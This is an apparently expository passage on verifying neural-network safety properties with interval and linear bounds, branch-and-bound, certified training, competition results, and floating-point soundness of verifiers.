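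To choose which input to cut, ReluVal multiplies each input's width by the largest slope that interval arithmetic allows anywhere in the box, and picks the input with the largest product. On the small network, y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2), this rule would cut x2 twice and then x1, whereas the rule based on the slope at the box's centre never cuts x1. ReluVal also uses the monotonicity test, and it runs the network at the centres of doubtful boxes, so it can return a counterexample.

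Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten original aircraft specifications. The table shows five of them.

| Specification | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Over 123 hours, unfinished | 4.1 hours |
| 2 | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| 6 | 1 | 61.2 hours | 47 seconds |
| 9 | 1 | 32.3 hours | 4.3 hours |

ReluVal's reported average speed-up over Reluplex is 200 times, but on these ten specifications it ranged from almost nothing to more than 4,700 times. ReluVal also spread its boxes over several processor cores, which is hard to do with Reluplex, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware.

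A second experiment, with ReluVal, is more informative about interval analysis itself. Symbolic formulas saved up to 99.99 percent of the running time compared with plain intervals and bisection. The rule for choosing which side to cut saved up to 96 percent compared with cutting the inputs in turn, and the monotonicity test saved about 17 percent. Better bounds gave by far the largest saving of the three, an effect that Xiang and colleagues did not measure separately in 2018.

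### Two lines around each activation

A verifier can avoid dropping a formula at an undecided ReLU by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, did this in Neurify, the successor to ReluVal. If the sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. For z in [−1, 1], they are (z + 1)/2 and z/2, which are half a unit apart. ReluVal would have used the constants 1 and 0. The linear bounds help because they are closer together and because they still depend on the inputs through z. Wang and colleagues report that this linear relaxation removed on average about 60 percent more of the excess than ReluVal's method.

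CROWN, also from 2018, applies the idea to general activation functions. In the small network with tanh activations, z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and z2 = x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1] on the unit square. The output is tanh(z1) − tanh(z2), so CROWN gets a lower bound from a line below tanh(z1) and a line above tanh(z2).

For positive numbers, tanh gets flatter as z grows, so its graph lies above the straight line between any two of its points. The line through (0, 0) and (2, 0.964) therefore gives a lower bound:

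tanh(z1) ≥ 0.482·z1.

On [−1, 1], the graph bends upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, so the line between its ends would cross it. Instead, fix a line at the left end, (−1, −0.762), and tilt it until it just touches the graph at some t > 0. There the line and the graph have the same slope:

(tanh(t) + 0.762)/(t + 1) = 1 − tanh²(t).

The solution is t ≈ 0.458, where the slope is 0.816, so

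tanh(z2) ≤ 0.055 + 0.816·z2.

Carrying the lines back to the input means replacing z1 and z2 with their formulas:

y ≥ 0.482·(x1 + x2) − 0.055 − 0.816·(x1 − x2) = −0.055 − 0.334·x1 + 1.298·x2.

The two opposing effects of x1 now partly cancel. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it equals −0.389. Interval arithmetic gave −0.762, and the true minimum is 0. The upper bound uses a line above where the lower bound used a line below, and vice versa. Taking the tangent at the middle of the interval as the line above tanh(z1) gives 1.632, compared with 1.726 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 1.523.

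In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution from the output back to the input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. For a lower bound, the verifier replaces each neuron's value with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When only inputs remain, it finds the smallest value over the box by setting inputs with positive coefficients to their minimum and those with negative coefficients to their maximum.

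Bounding each neuron with a pair of lines takes much more arithmetic than using plain intervals. Each pair depends on the interval of the neuron's weighted sum, so the verifier first has to bound every earlier neuron in the same way. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, this takes roughly L·n/2 times as much arithmetic as an interval calculation, or about 150 times as much for six layers of 50 neurons.

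#### Choosing better lines

There is some freedom in the choice of lines. Any line that touches tanh at a point t of at least 0.458 stays above it on [−1, 1]. With t = 0.907, the slope is 0.482, the same as that of the line below tanh(z1). The input x1 then cancels completely, leaving

y ≥ −0.283 + 0.964·x2.

This line is worse than the original near z2 = −1, but it raises the specification's lower bound from −0.389 to −0.283. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, searches for such lines by adjusting them in small steps to improve the final bound.

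If outputs of −0.25 or less are unsafe, the best lines narrowly fail to prove safety on the whole square. Cutting the square once across x1 gives two halves with lower bounds of −0.160 and −0.132, so the proof needs two boxes and three calculations. Plain intervals needed six boxes and 11 calculations, though each calculation took less work.

The advantage grows as the boxes shrink. The table compares the excess widths on squares centred at (0.5, 0.5), using the lines from the first calculation.

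| Side of the square | Intervals | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.0842 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.00003 |

Making the square ten times smaller reduces the interval excess about tenfold and the linear excess about a hundredfold. A smooth curve is nearly straight on a short interval, so the gap between the two lines bounding it shrinks quadratically with the interval's width. Linear relaxation is therefore second-order for smooth activations, which avoids most of the clustering of small boxes around an interior minimum. For an undecided ReLU, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the width, but it disappears once a box is small enough to decide the ReLU.

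### Cutting a neuron's range

Tight lines don't make it practical to bisect an image. Consider an artificial network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, each between −1 and 1. Let s be the mean of the inputs, and let

y = ReLU(s) − ½·ReLU(2s).

The output is always 0. Suppose outputs of 0.4 and above are unsafe. Linear relaxation can't prove the network safe, because at s = 0 it allows ReLU(s) to be as high as 0.5 while ReLU(2s) is 0.

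Halving the range of one pixel narrows the range of s, which starts with a width of 2, by only 1/784. A bisection search has to halve the ranges of about 314 pixels before the bound falls below 0.4, which produces more than 10^94 boxes.

We can instead cut the range of s at zero. If s ≥ 0, then ReLU(s) = s and ReLU(2s) ≥ 2s, so y ≤ 0. If s ≤ 0, then ReLU(s) = 0 and ReLU(2s) ≥ 0, so again y ≤ 0. These two cases complete the proof, however many pixels there are.

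Cutting an undecided ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error, because the ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Cutting all k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases. But a small change to an image usually leaves most ReLUs decided, and many cases need no further cuts because their bounds already exclude the unsafe region.

Neurify cuts neurons instead of inputs. It computes linear bounds and looks for the undecided ReLU with the most influence on the output. It then gives a linear solver two cases, one where that neuron's sum is at most 0 and one where it is above 0. If the solver finds a possible violation, Neurify runs the network on that input to check whether it is real, and cuts another neuron if it isn't. Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

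#### Where to cut a smooth function

A smooth activation never becomes linear, so no single cut removes its error. It also has no obvious cutting point, and the choice affects the bounds. In the small network, z1 runs from 0 to 2. Cutting it in the middle gives lower bounds of −0.082 for z1 ≤ 1 and 0 for z1 ≥ 1, using the best lines in each case. The proof then covers any unsafe region below −0.082, while halving the input x1 reached only −0.160. Cutting at 0.8 instead gives bounds of −0.055 and −0.048, which raises the overall bound to −0.055. The earlier cut works better because tanh bends most sharply in the lower half of the interval, so cutting there leaves two pieces that are more nearly straight.

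GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses cutting points before verification. For each kind of activation, it goes through a fine grid of possible intervals and finds the cutting point in each that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut. It stores these points in a table and looks up the nearest entry during verification. Each model needs only one table, which took from 49 seconds to prepare for a logistic network to about 13 minutes for a network with multiplications.

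The second choice is which neuron to cut. Computing the full bounds for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates them. A cut changes only the lines of the activations immediately after the neuron. GenBaB recomputes those lines, then skips the earlier layers by using a formula saved from its first pass that bounds the neuron directly in terms of the inputs. An older rule for ReLU networks stops at the previous layer and ignores the remaining linear terms.

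Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. The network's label had to stay the same when every value changed by up to 1/255 of its range. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a violation, kept up to 100 of the rest, and allowed 300 seconds for each. In the table, "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons.

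| Activation and size | No cutting | Older rule, cuts in the middle | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of neuron. On the smaller sine network, the new rule alone raised the number of proofs from 9 to 56, and the prepared cutting points added 4 more. The cutting points helped most with GELU, where they raised the number of proofs on the smallest network from 74 to 82.

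Cutting has less effect when the first bounds are very loose. On a six-layer tanh network for recognizing handwritten digits, GenBaB verified 65 of 100 images, the same number as without cutting. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the network wasn't trained to be robust.

They also tested small vision transformers, which combine ReLUs with multiplication, division and exponentials. On the smallest, the general method raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49, out of at most 67 possible, but cutting only the ReLUs already gave 47. The general method also added little on a power-grid problem whose specification itself contains sines and products. The verifier proved 16 of 23 instances without cutting, 21 by cutting only ReLUs with GenBaB's rule for choosing them, and 22 with the full method. The remaining instance had a counterexample.

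### Training a network for its verifier

An engineer can change the network instead of the verifier. Interval bound propagation, the 2018 training method that also merges the last layer's comparisons, computes interval bounds on the scores over a whole box of changed versions of each training image. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores the bounds allow, rather than the scores for the original image. This penalises weights whose effects cancel in the true output but add up in the interval calculation.

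A small classification task shows both the potential and the limits. Take the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The output should be positive near the first two and negative near the others, even if each coordinate changes by up to r. The network

y = |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|

does this for every r below 1, because its output is positive whenever the inputs have the same sign and negative whenever they have opposite signs. It needs only four ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Around (1, 1), however, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of (2 − 2r) − 4r, so it can prove this network correct only for r below ⅓.

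Subtracting 2r inside each of the four ReLUs raises the lower bound to 2 − 4r, so the proof works for every r below ½. Interval-based training should favour this change, and no network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs can do better.

To see why, suppose all four interval proofs succeed for some r ≥ ½. Then the sum of the lower bounds for the two positive points exceeds the sum of the upper bounds for the two negative ones, so at least one hidden neuron must contribute a positive amount to the difference. Let that neuron be ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b), let S = |w1| + |w2|, and suppose its output weight is positive. (If the weight is negative, the same argument works with the labels swapped.) Within each box, the neuron's sum can move by r·S in either direction.

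- If w1 and w2 have the same sign, the sums at the positive points are b + S and b − S, so their lower ends are at most b + (1 − r)·S. The sums at the negative points are b + d and b − d for some d, and their upper ends average b + r·S. ReLU is convex, so the negative points contribute at least 2·ReLU(b + r·S). Since r ≥ ½, the positive points contribute no more than that.
- If the signs differ, the sums at the negative points are b + S and b − S, and those at the positive points lie between them, equally far from b. By convexity, the negative points again contribute at least as much, even before the boxes are taken into account.

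No neuron can make a positive contribution, which contradicts the assumption.

More layers remove this particular limit. With t = 1 − r, the expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x/t)) equals 1 when x ≥ t and 0 when x ≤ 0, and interval arithmetic computes both values exactly. One more layer can classify these zeros and ones exactly, so the interval proof works for every r below 1. But the weights contain 1/t, which grows without bound as r approaches 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev have proved more general limits on what interval analysis can establish.

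#### The cost in accuracy

Newer training methods mix the interval objective with ordinary adversarial training, which searches for input changes that fool the network and trains it to classify those inputs correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for six image classifiers trained with one such method, MTL-IBP. The table shows the three wider networks. "Certified" means that the network labels the image correctly and alpha-beta-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that no permitted change alters the label.

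| Images and permitted change | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Requiring robustness to changes four times as large reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by almost 28 percentage points. The report gives no figures for the same networks with ordinary training, but classifiers trained that way routinely exceed 90 percent on CIFAR-10.

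These networks still need a strong verifier. Because of timeouts, the first network's certified accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3 to about 74.6 percent. A narrower version had lower ordinary accuracy (83.5 percent) but higher certified accuracy (66.0 percent) and fewer than half as many timeouts. The wider network may be less robust, or just harder to verify.

### Where verifiers stand in 2026

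The speed records of 2018 are now out of date. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs all verifiers on machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, 24 of them in the main track.

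The best tool on each set gets 100 points, so the maximum in the main track was 2,400. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won with 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. The winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, by proof or counterexample. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

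The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Activations | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | ReLU, logistic, sine and cosine | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Includes softmax | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | ReLU | 160 of 200 |
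| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | ReLU | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Sign function | 36 of 45 |

Two other tools also solved all 186 aircraft instances, most of them probably within seconds. Reluplex had taken days for some of the same specifications.

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 specifications change only one pixel, so a network with 138 million parameters can be easier to verify than a transformer with 70,000. On the traffic sign networks, all 36 solved instances were counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance safe. These networks use the sign function, which jumps between values and makes narrow bounds hard to obtain.

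The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, a surprising score to treat with caution. The problem set's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

Leading tools still cut inputs when a network has few of them. PyRAT cuts inputs on smaller networks and problems, and ReLU neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, which scored 98.9 out of 100 on the aircraft problems, cuts inputs and neurons at the same time. The competition report doesn't specify whether alpha-beta-CROWN cuts inputs or neurons on these problems, but the tutorial on using it for control describes cutting the most sensitive input.

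### When plain intervals are enough

Agate, another entry in the 2026 competition, is close to Algorithm 1. It combines plain interval arithmetic with bisection of the inputs, and is an early version of a tool by a single developer, David Shriver. It finished last with a score of 0, mainly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, but the bug didn't affect its proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, computes CROWN bounds and optimises the lines, but never cuts anything. The table compares how many instances each tool proved safe.

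| Problem | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Distorted digits | 792 | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| Malware classification | About 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

With five inputs, loose bounds and many cuts proved more than tight bounds without cuts. With 30 inputs, the two approaches did about equally well. With hundreds of inputs, plain intervals proved nothing. All of Agate's 254 proofs came from problems with at most 100 inputs.

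Even on the aircraft networks, cutting works better with tight bounds than with loose ones. Alpha-beta-CROWN took less than two seconds on each of three instances that Agate solved in 97, 51 and 38 seconds. Everett and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined cutting with CROWN.

Plain intervals do better than tighter bounds when the margin is wide enough to need few cuts or none. This is true of the small network when only outputs of −0.8 or less are unsafe. Interval calculations take little compute, need no solver and are easy to program, and in such cases a verifier with tighter bounds would take longer to reach the same verdict.

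## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

The soundness proof for Algorithm 1 assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers store most real numbers approximately, so a verifier makes small rounding errors when it calculates its bounds. The network also makes rounding errors when it runs, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

### A bound on the wrong side

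Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about 7 decimal digits and double precision about 16. The danger is easier to see with fewer digits, so suppose a computer keeps two decimals of each tanh value.

In this example, the small network y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) is unsafe if its output is 0.445 or less anywhere in the input box. The box has x1 from 0.9995 to 1 and x2 from 0.5 to 1. The output at (1, 0.5) is about 0.443, so the network is unsafe. The interval formula for the lower bound is tanh(1.4995) − tanh(0.5).

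| Calculation | First tanh | Second tanh | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90506 | 0.46212 | 0.44294 | Doubtful |
| Rounded to nearest | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 | Discarded as safe |
| Rounded outward | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | Doubtful |

With ordinary rounding, the lower bound ends up above a value the network really produces. Algorithm 1 would discard the box and return "Safe".

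Rounding can make the algorithm miss a violation only if the rounding error is larger than the violation. Suppose outputs of c or less are unsafe and some input gives the output c − h. The exact lower bound of every box containing that input is at most c − h, so the algorithm can discard such a box only if rounding raises the bound by more than h. If no bound is off by more than δ, a "Safe" verdict still proves that every output is above c − δ.

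Xiang and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 in Matlab, which uses double precision by default, and they don't describe any control of rounding. Their networks were small, so unless the weights were enormous, the rounding errors were probably far below a billionth. Their "Safe" verdicts are very likely correct, but strictly speaking they aren't proofs.

Other verifiers have given false verdicts for this reason. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs to an already trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solvers that some verifiers call. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, repeated that attack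 on eight verifier set-ups. It succeeded against three, all of which relied on optimisation.

### Rounding outward

The remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as in the last row of the table. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, lets a program choose the rounding direction for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Interval arithmetic needs little change, because it already computes the two ends separately. Its proof by induction requires only that each computed interval contain the exact one, and outward rounding preserves this. A few details need care:

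- The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a program has to round the ends of the input box outward too. It must round the edge of the unsafe region toward the safe outputs.
- When the program bisects a box, both halves must use the same stored midpoint, or inputs could fall between them.
- In the centre-and-radius form, the radius must also cover the rounding error in the centre.

Outward rounding makes the boxes slightly wider, which changes the condition on the tolerance ε. If rounding moves a bound by at most δ, a doubtful box of width w has a true output within γw + δ of the unsafe region. Algorithm 1 is then certain to return "Safe" when γε + δ is less than the margin m. If m is smaller than δ, a smaller tolerance may not help.

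Rounding in a chosen direction adds no multiplications. The program can compute all of a layer's lower bounds rounding down, then all its upper bounds rounding up. However, the fast matrix routines on graphics processors generally round to nearest. A verifier that uses them can instead widen each interval by a limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about

n × u × (|w1·x1| + … + |wn·xn|),

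where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double. This takes a third multiplication per weight, in addition to the usual two. With 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.006 in single precision and 10^−11 in double. A verifier that works in single precision therefore can't simply assume that rounding is negligible.

The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, describe it as floating-point sound, but only on CPUs. It uses GPUs for large networks, so a user may have to choose between speed and that guarantee.

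### Tanh and exponentials

IEEE 754 doesn't require correct rounding for tanh or the exponential function. Programs usually get these functions from a mathematical library, and the results depend on which one, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They discuss MUSL and CORE-MATH. According to MUSL's documentation, most of its functions should have a small error when the computer rounds to nearest. CORE-MATH is designed to return the floating-point number nearest to the exact result, and its algorithms have formal proofs.

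Changing the rounding direction before calling tanh is therefore not enough. If the library's error is known to be at most k steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers, the verifier can move k steps outward from the returned value. Without a proven limit, it has no rigorous bound. One way to reduce the work is to write

tanh(z) = 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1).

The exponential appears only once, so a rigorous interval for it gives a rigorous interval for tanh using basic arithmetic.

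Library errors can also break the assumption that the activation is monotone. SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), is a substitute for tanh that takes less computation and never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues found that in single precision it gives 0.9375 at z = 15 but about 0.93749994 at z ≈ 15.0000029. Applying the endpoint formula to these two inputs gives a lower bound above the upper bound.

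This kind of failure is not rare. Manino and colleagues wrote 57 basic properties of activation functions, such as monotonicity and symmetry, and tested them on all possible single-precision inputs. Only 44 held for the C code.

### The ideal network and the deployed one

Interval analysis with outward rounding proves a statement about the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network is a program on a particular machine, and its output can fall outside a correct enclosure of the ideal network's output.

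One cause is the order of additions. In single precision, 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 gives 2 when added from left to right. But 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0. A verifier that uses the first order doesn't have to round and gets the exact answer, [2, 2], but a deployed program that uses the second order returns 0.

Precision can also change the result, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Programs that divide a sum among several processor cores may add the terms in a different order each time they run.

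Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. The intervals also contain the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. If that order is unknown or varies, the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the deployed output. The same holds for the linear relaxation and zonotope methods they examined.

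To test this, they altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. One version labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11 percent in the other. The behaviour of other versions depended on the order of additions, and for some of these, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to change it. All ten verifier set-ups caught the easiest order-dependent fault but missed the hardest one and the precision-dependent fault.

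These networks were built to deceive verifiers, and the hardest one did not misbehave in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it. The experiment shows that an attacker could hide a fault from a verifier, but not how often ordinary networks fail this way. Manino and colleagues provide some evidence on ordinary networks. They translated competition problems with known counterexamples into C, and a counterexample still worked in 206 of 208 cases. This doesn't test whether proofs of safety also survive the translation.

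Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, and expect that verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the deployed program. A cruder approach avoids the search by widening each neuron's interval by the error limit for a sum of n products, which holds for every order. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, this gives roughly [−6, 10], which contains both 0 and 2. The extra width is small for ordinary weights but large for weights chosen to cause trouble, for which the likely verdict is "Uncertain".

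This approach still requires a known precision, reliable bounds for the activation functions, and plain sums. Some fast methods for image networks also rearrange the multiplications, so they need their own error bounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers the deployed network for a different kind of proof, based on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

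### Verifying the program itself

A specification should also state which network it is about. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems, had no way to do this. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a number type to every input and output, so that a problem can specify single-precision values, for example. It also defines a version of the language for real numbers. But the network is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what each operation computes. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX doesn't fix the order of operations either, so specifying a number type doesn't fully determine the program's behaviour.

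An engineer can remove that ambiguity by verifying the network's source code. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the problems and a wrong one on 3 percent, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. Supplying the code for functions such as tanh made little difference. Verifying the exact program therefore takes a lot of computation, and so far it hasn't made the verdicts more reliable.

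### Tests with known answers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice when a tool returns "safe", because there may be no known counterexample to contradict it.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples in total. The networks use ReLU, logistic or tanh activations and were trained so that the usual attacks don't find the counterexamples, which forces a verifier to rely on its bounds. In the version for the 2025 competition, every instance had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues describe any "safe" verdict on it as a likely sign of a bug.

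Another test set in the competition consists of ReLU networks built from logical formulas with known answers, much like the networks in the NP-hardness proof. Half of its 100 instances are safe and half are unsafe, so a tool can't score well by always giving the same answer.

The competition has also had to decide when a counterexample is real. Earlier editions accepted inputs that slightly violated the problem's constraints, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could let two contradictory verdicts both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't be used against another tool's "safe" verdict.

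Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a correct one. Alpha-beta-CROWN and CORA each had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum, another ReLU verifier, had 58. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. But the organisers can detect a false "safe" verdict only if they know the answer or another tool finds a violation, so a clean record is evidence that a tool is reliable but doesn't prove it.

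### Proofs that another program can check

A more demanding approach is to make the verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The verifier can then contain errors without putting the result at risk.

For Algorithm 1, the list of final boxes would serve as a certificate. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the input set, recompute each enclosure with outward rounding, and compare it with the unsafe region. When outputs of −0.25 or less are unsafe, checking the small network takes six enclosures, while the search takes 11. Only the checker has to be rigorous, so the search could run on fast hardware with ordinary rounding. If a box fails the check by a tiny amount, the search can cut it again.

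Verifiers that use linear programming can provide a different kind of certificate, called a Farkas certificate. For the earlier output box with y1 ≤ 1 and the unsafe region where y1 + y2 ≥ 1.8 and y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5, the certificate is the list of multipliers 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying the three inequalities by these numbers and combining them gives 2.3 ≤ 2, which is false, so no point satisfies all three. Checking the multipliers takes only a few sums, even if finding them takes a long computation.

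*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores such multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) also checks exactly, accepting a certificate at each step of a search only if the exact equations and inequalities hold. Both methods are for networks made of linear pieces. Tanh networks need rigorous enclosures instead, because tanh of a fraction is generally not a fraction.

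The checker must also be reliable. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces proofs and checks them, but according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since built the first checker for network verification with a formal proof of its correctness.

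Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition. Such proofs would guard against errors in the verifier, but a certificate in exact fractions still applies only to the ideal network. To cover the deployed network, the inequalities would also have to account for rounding errors in the program that runs it.
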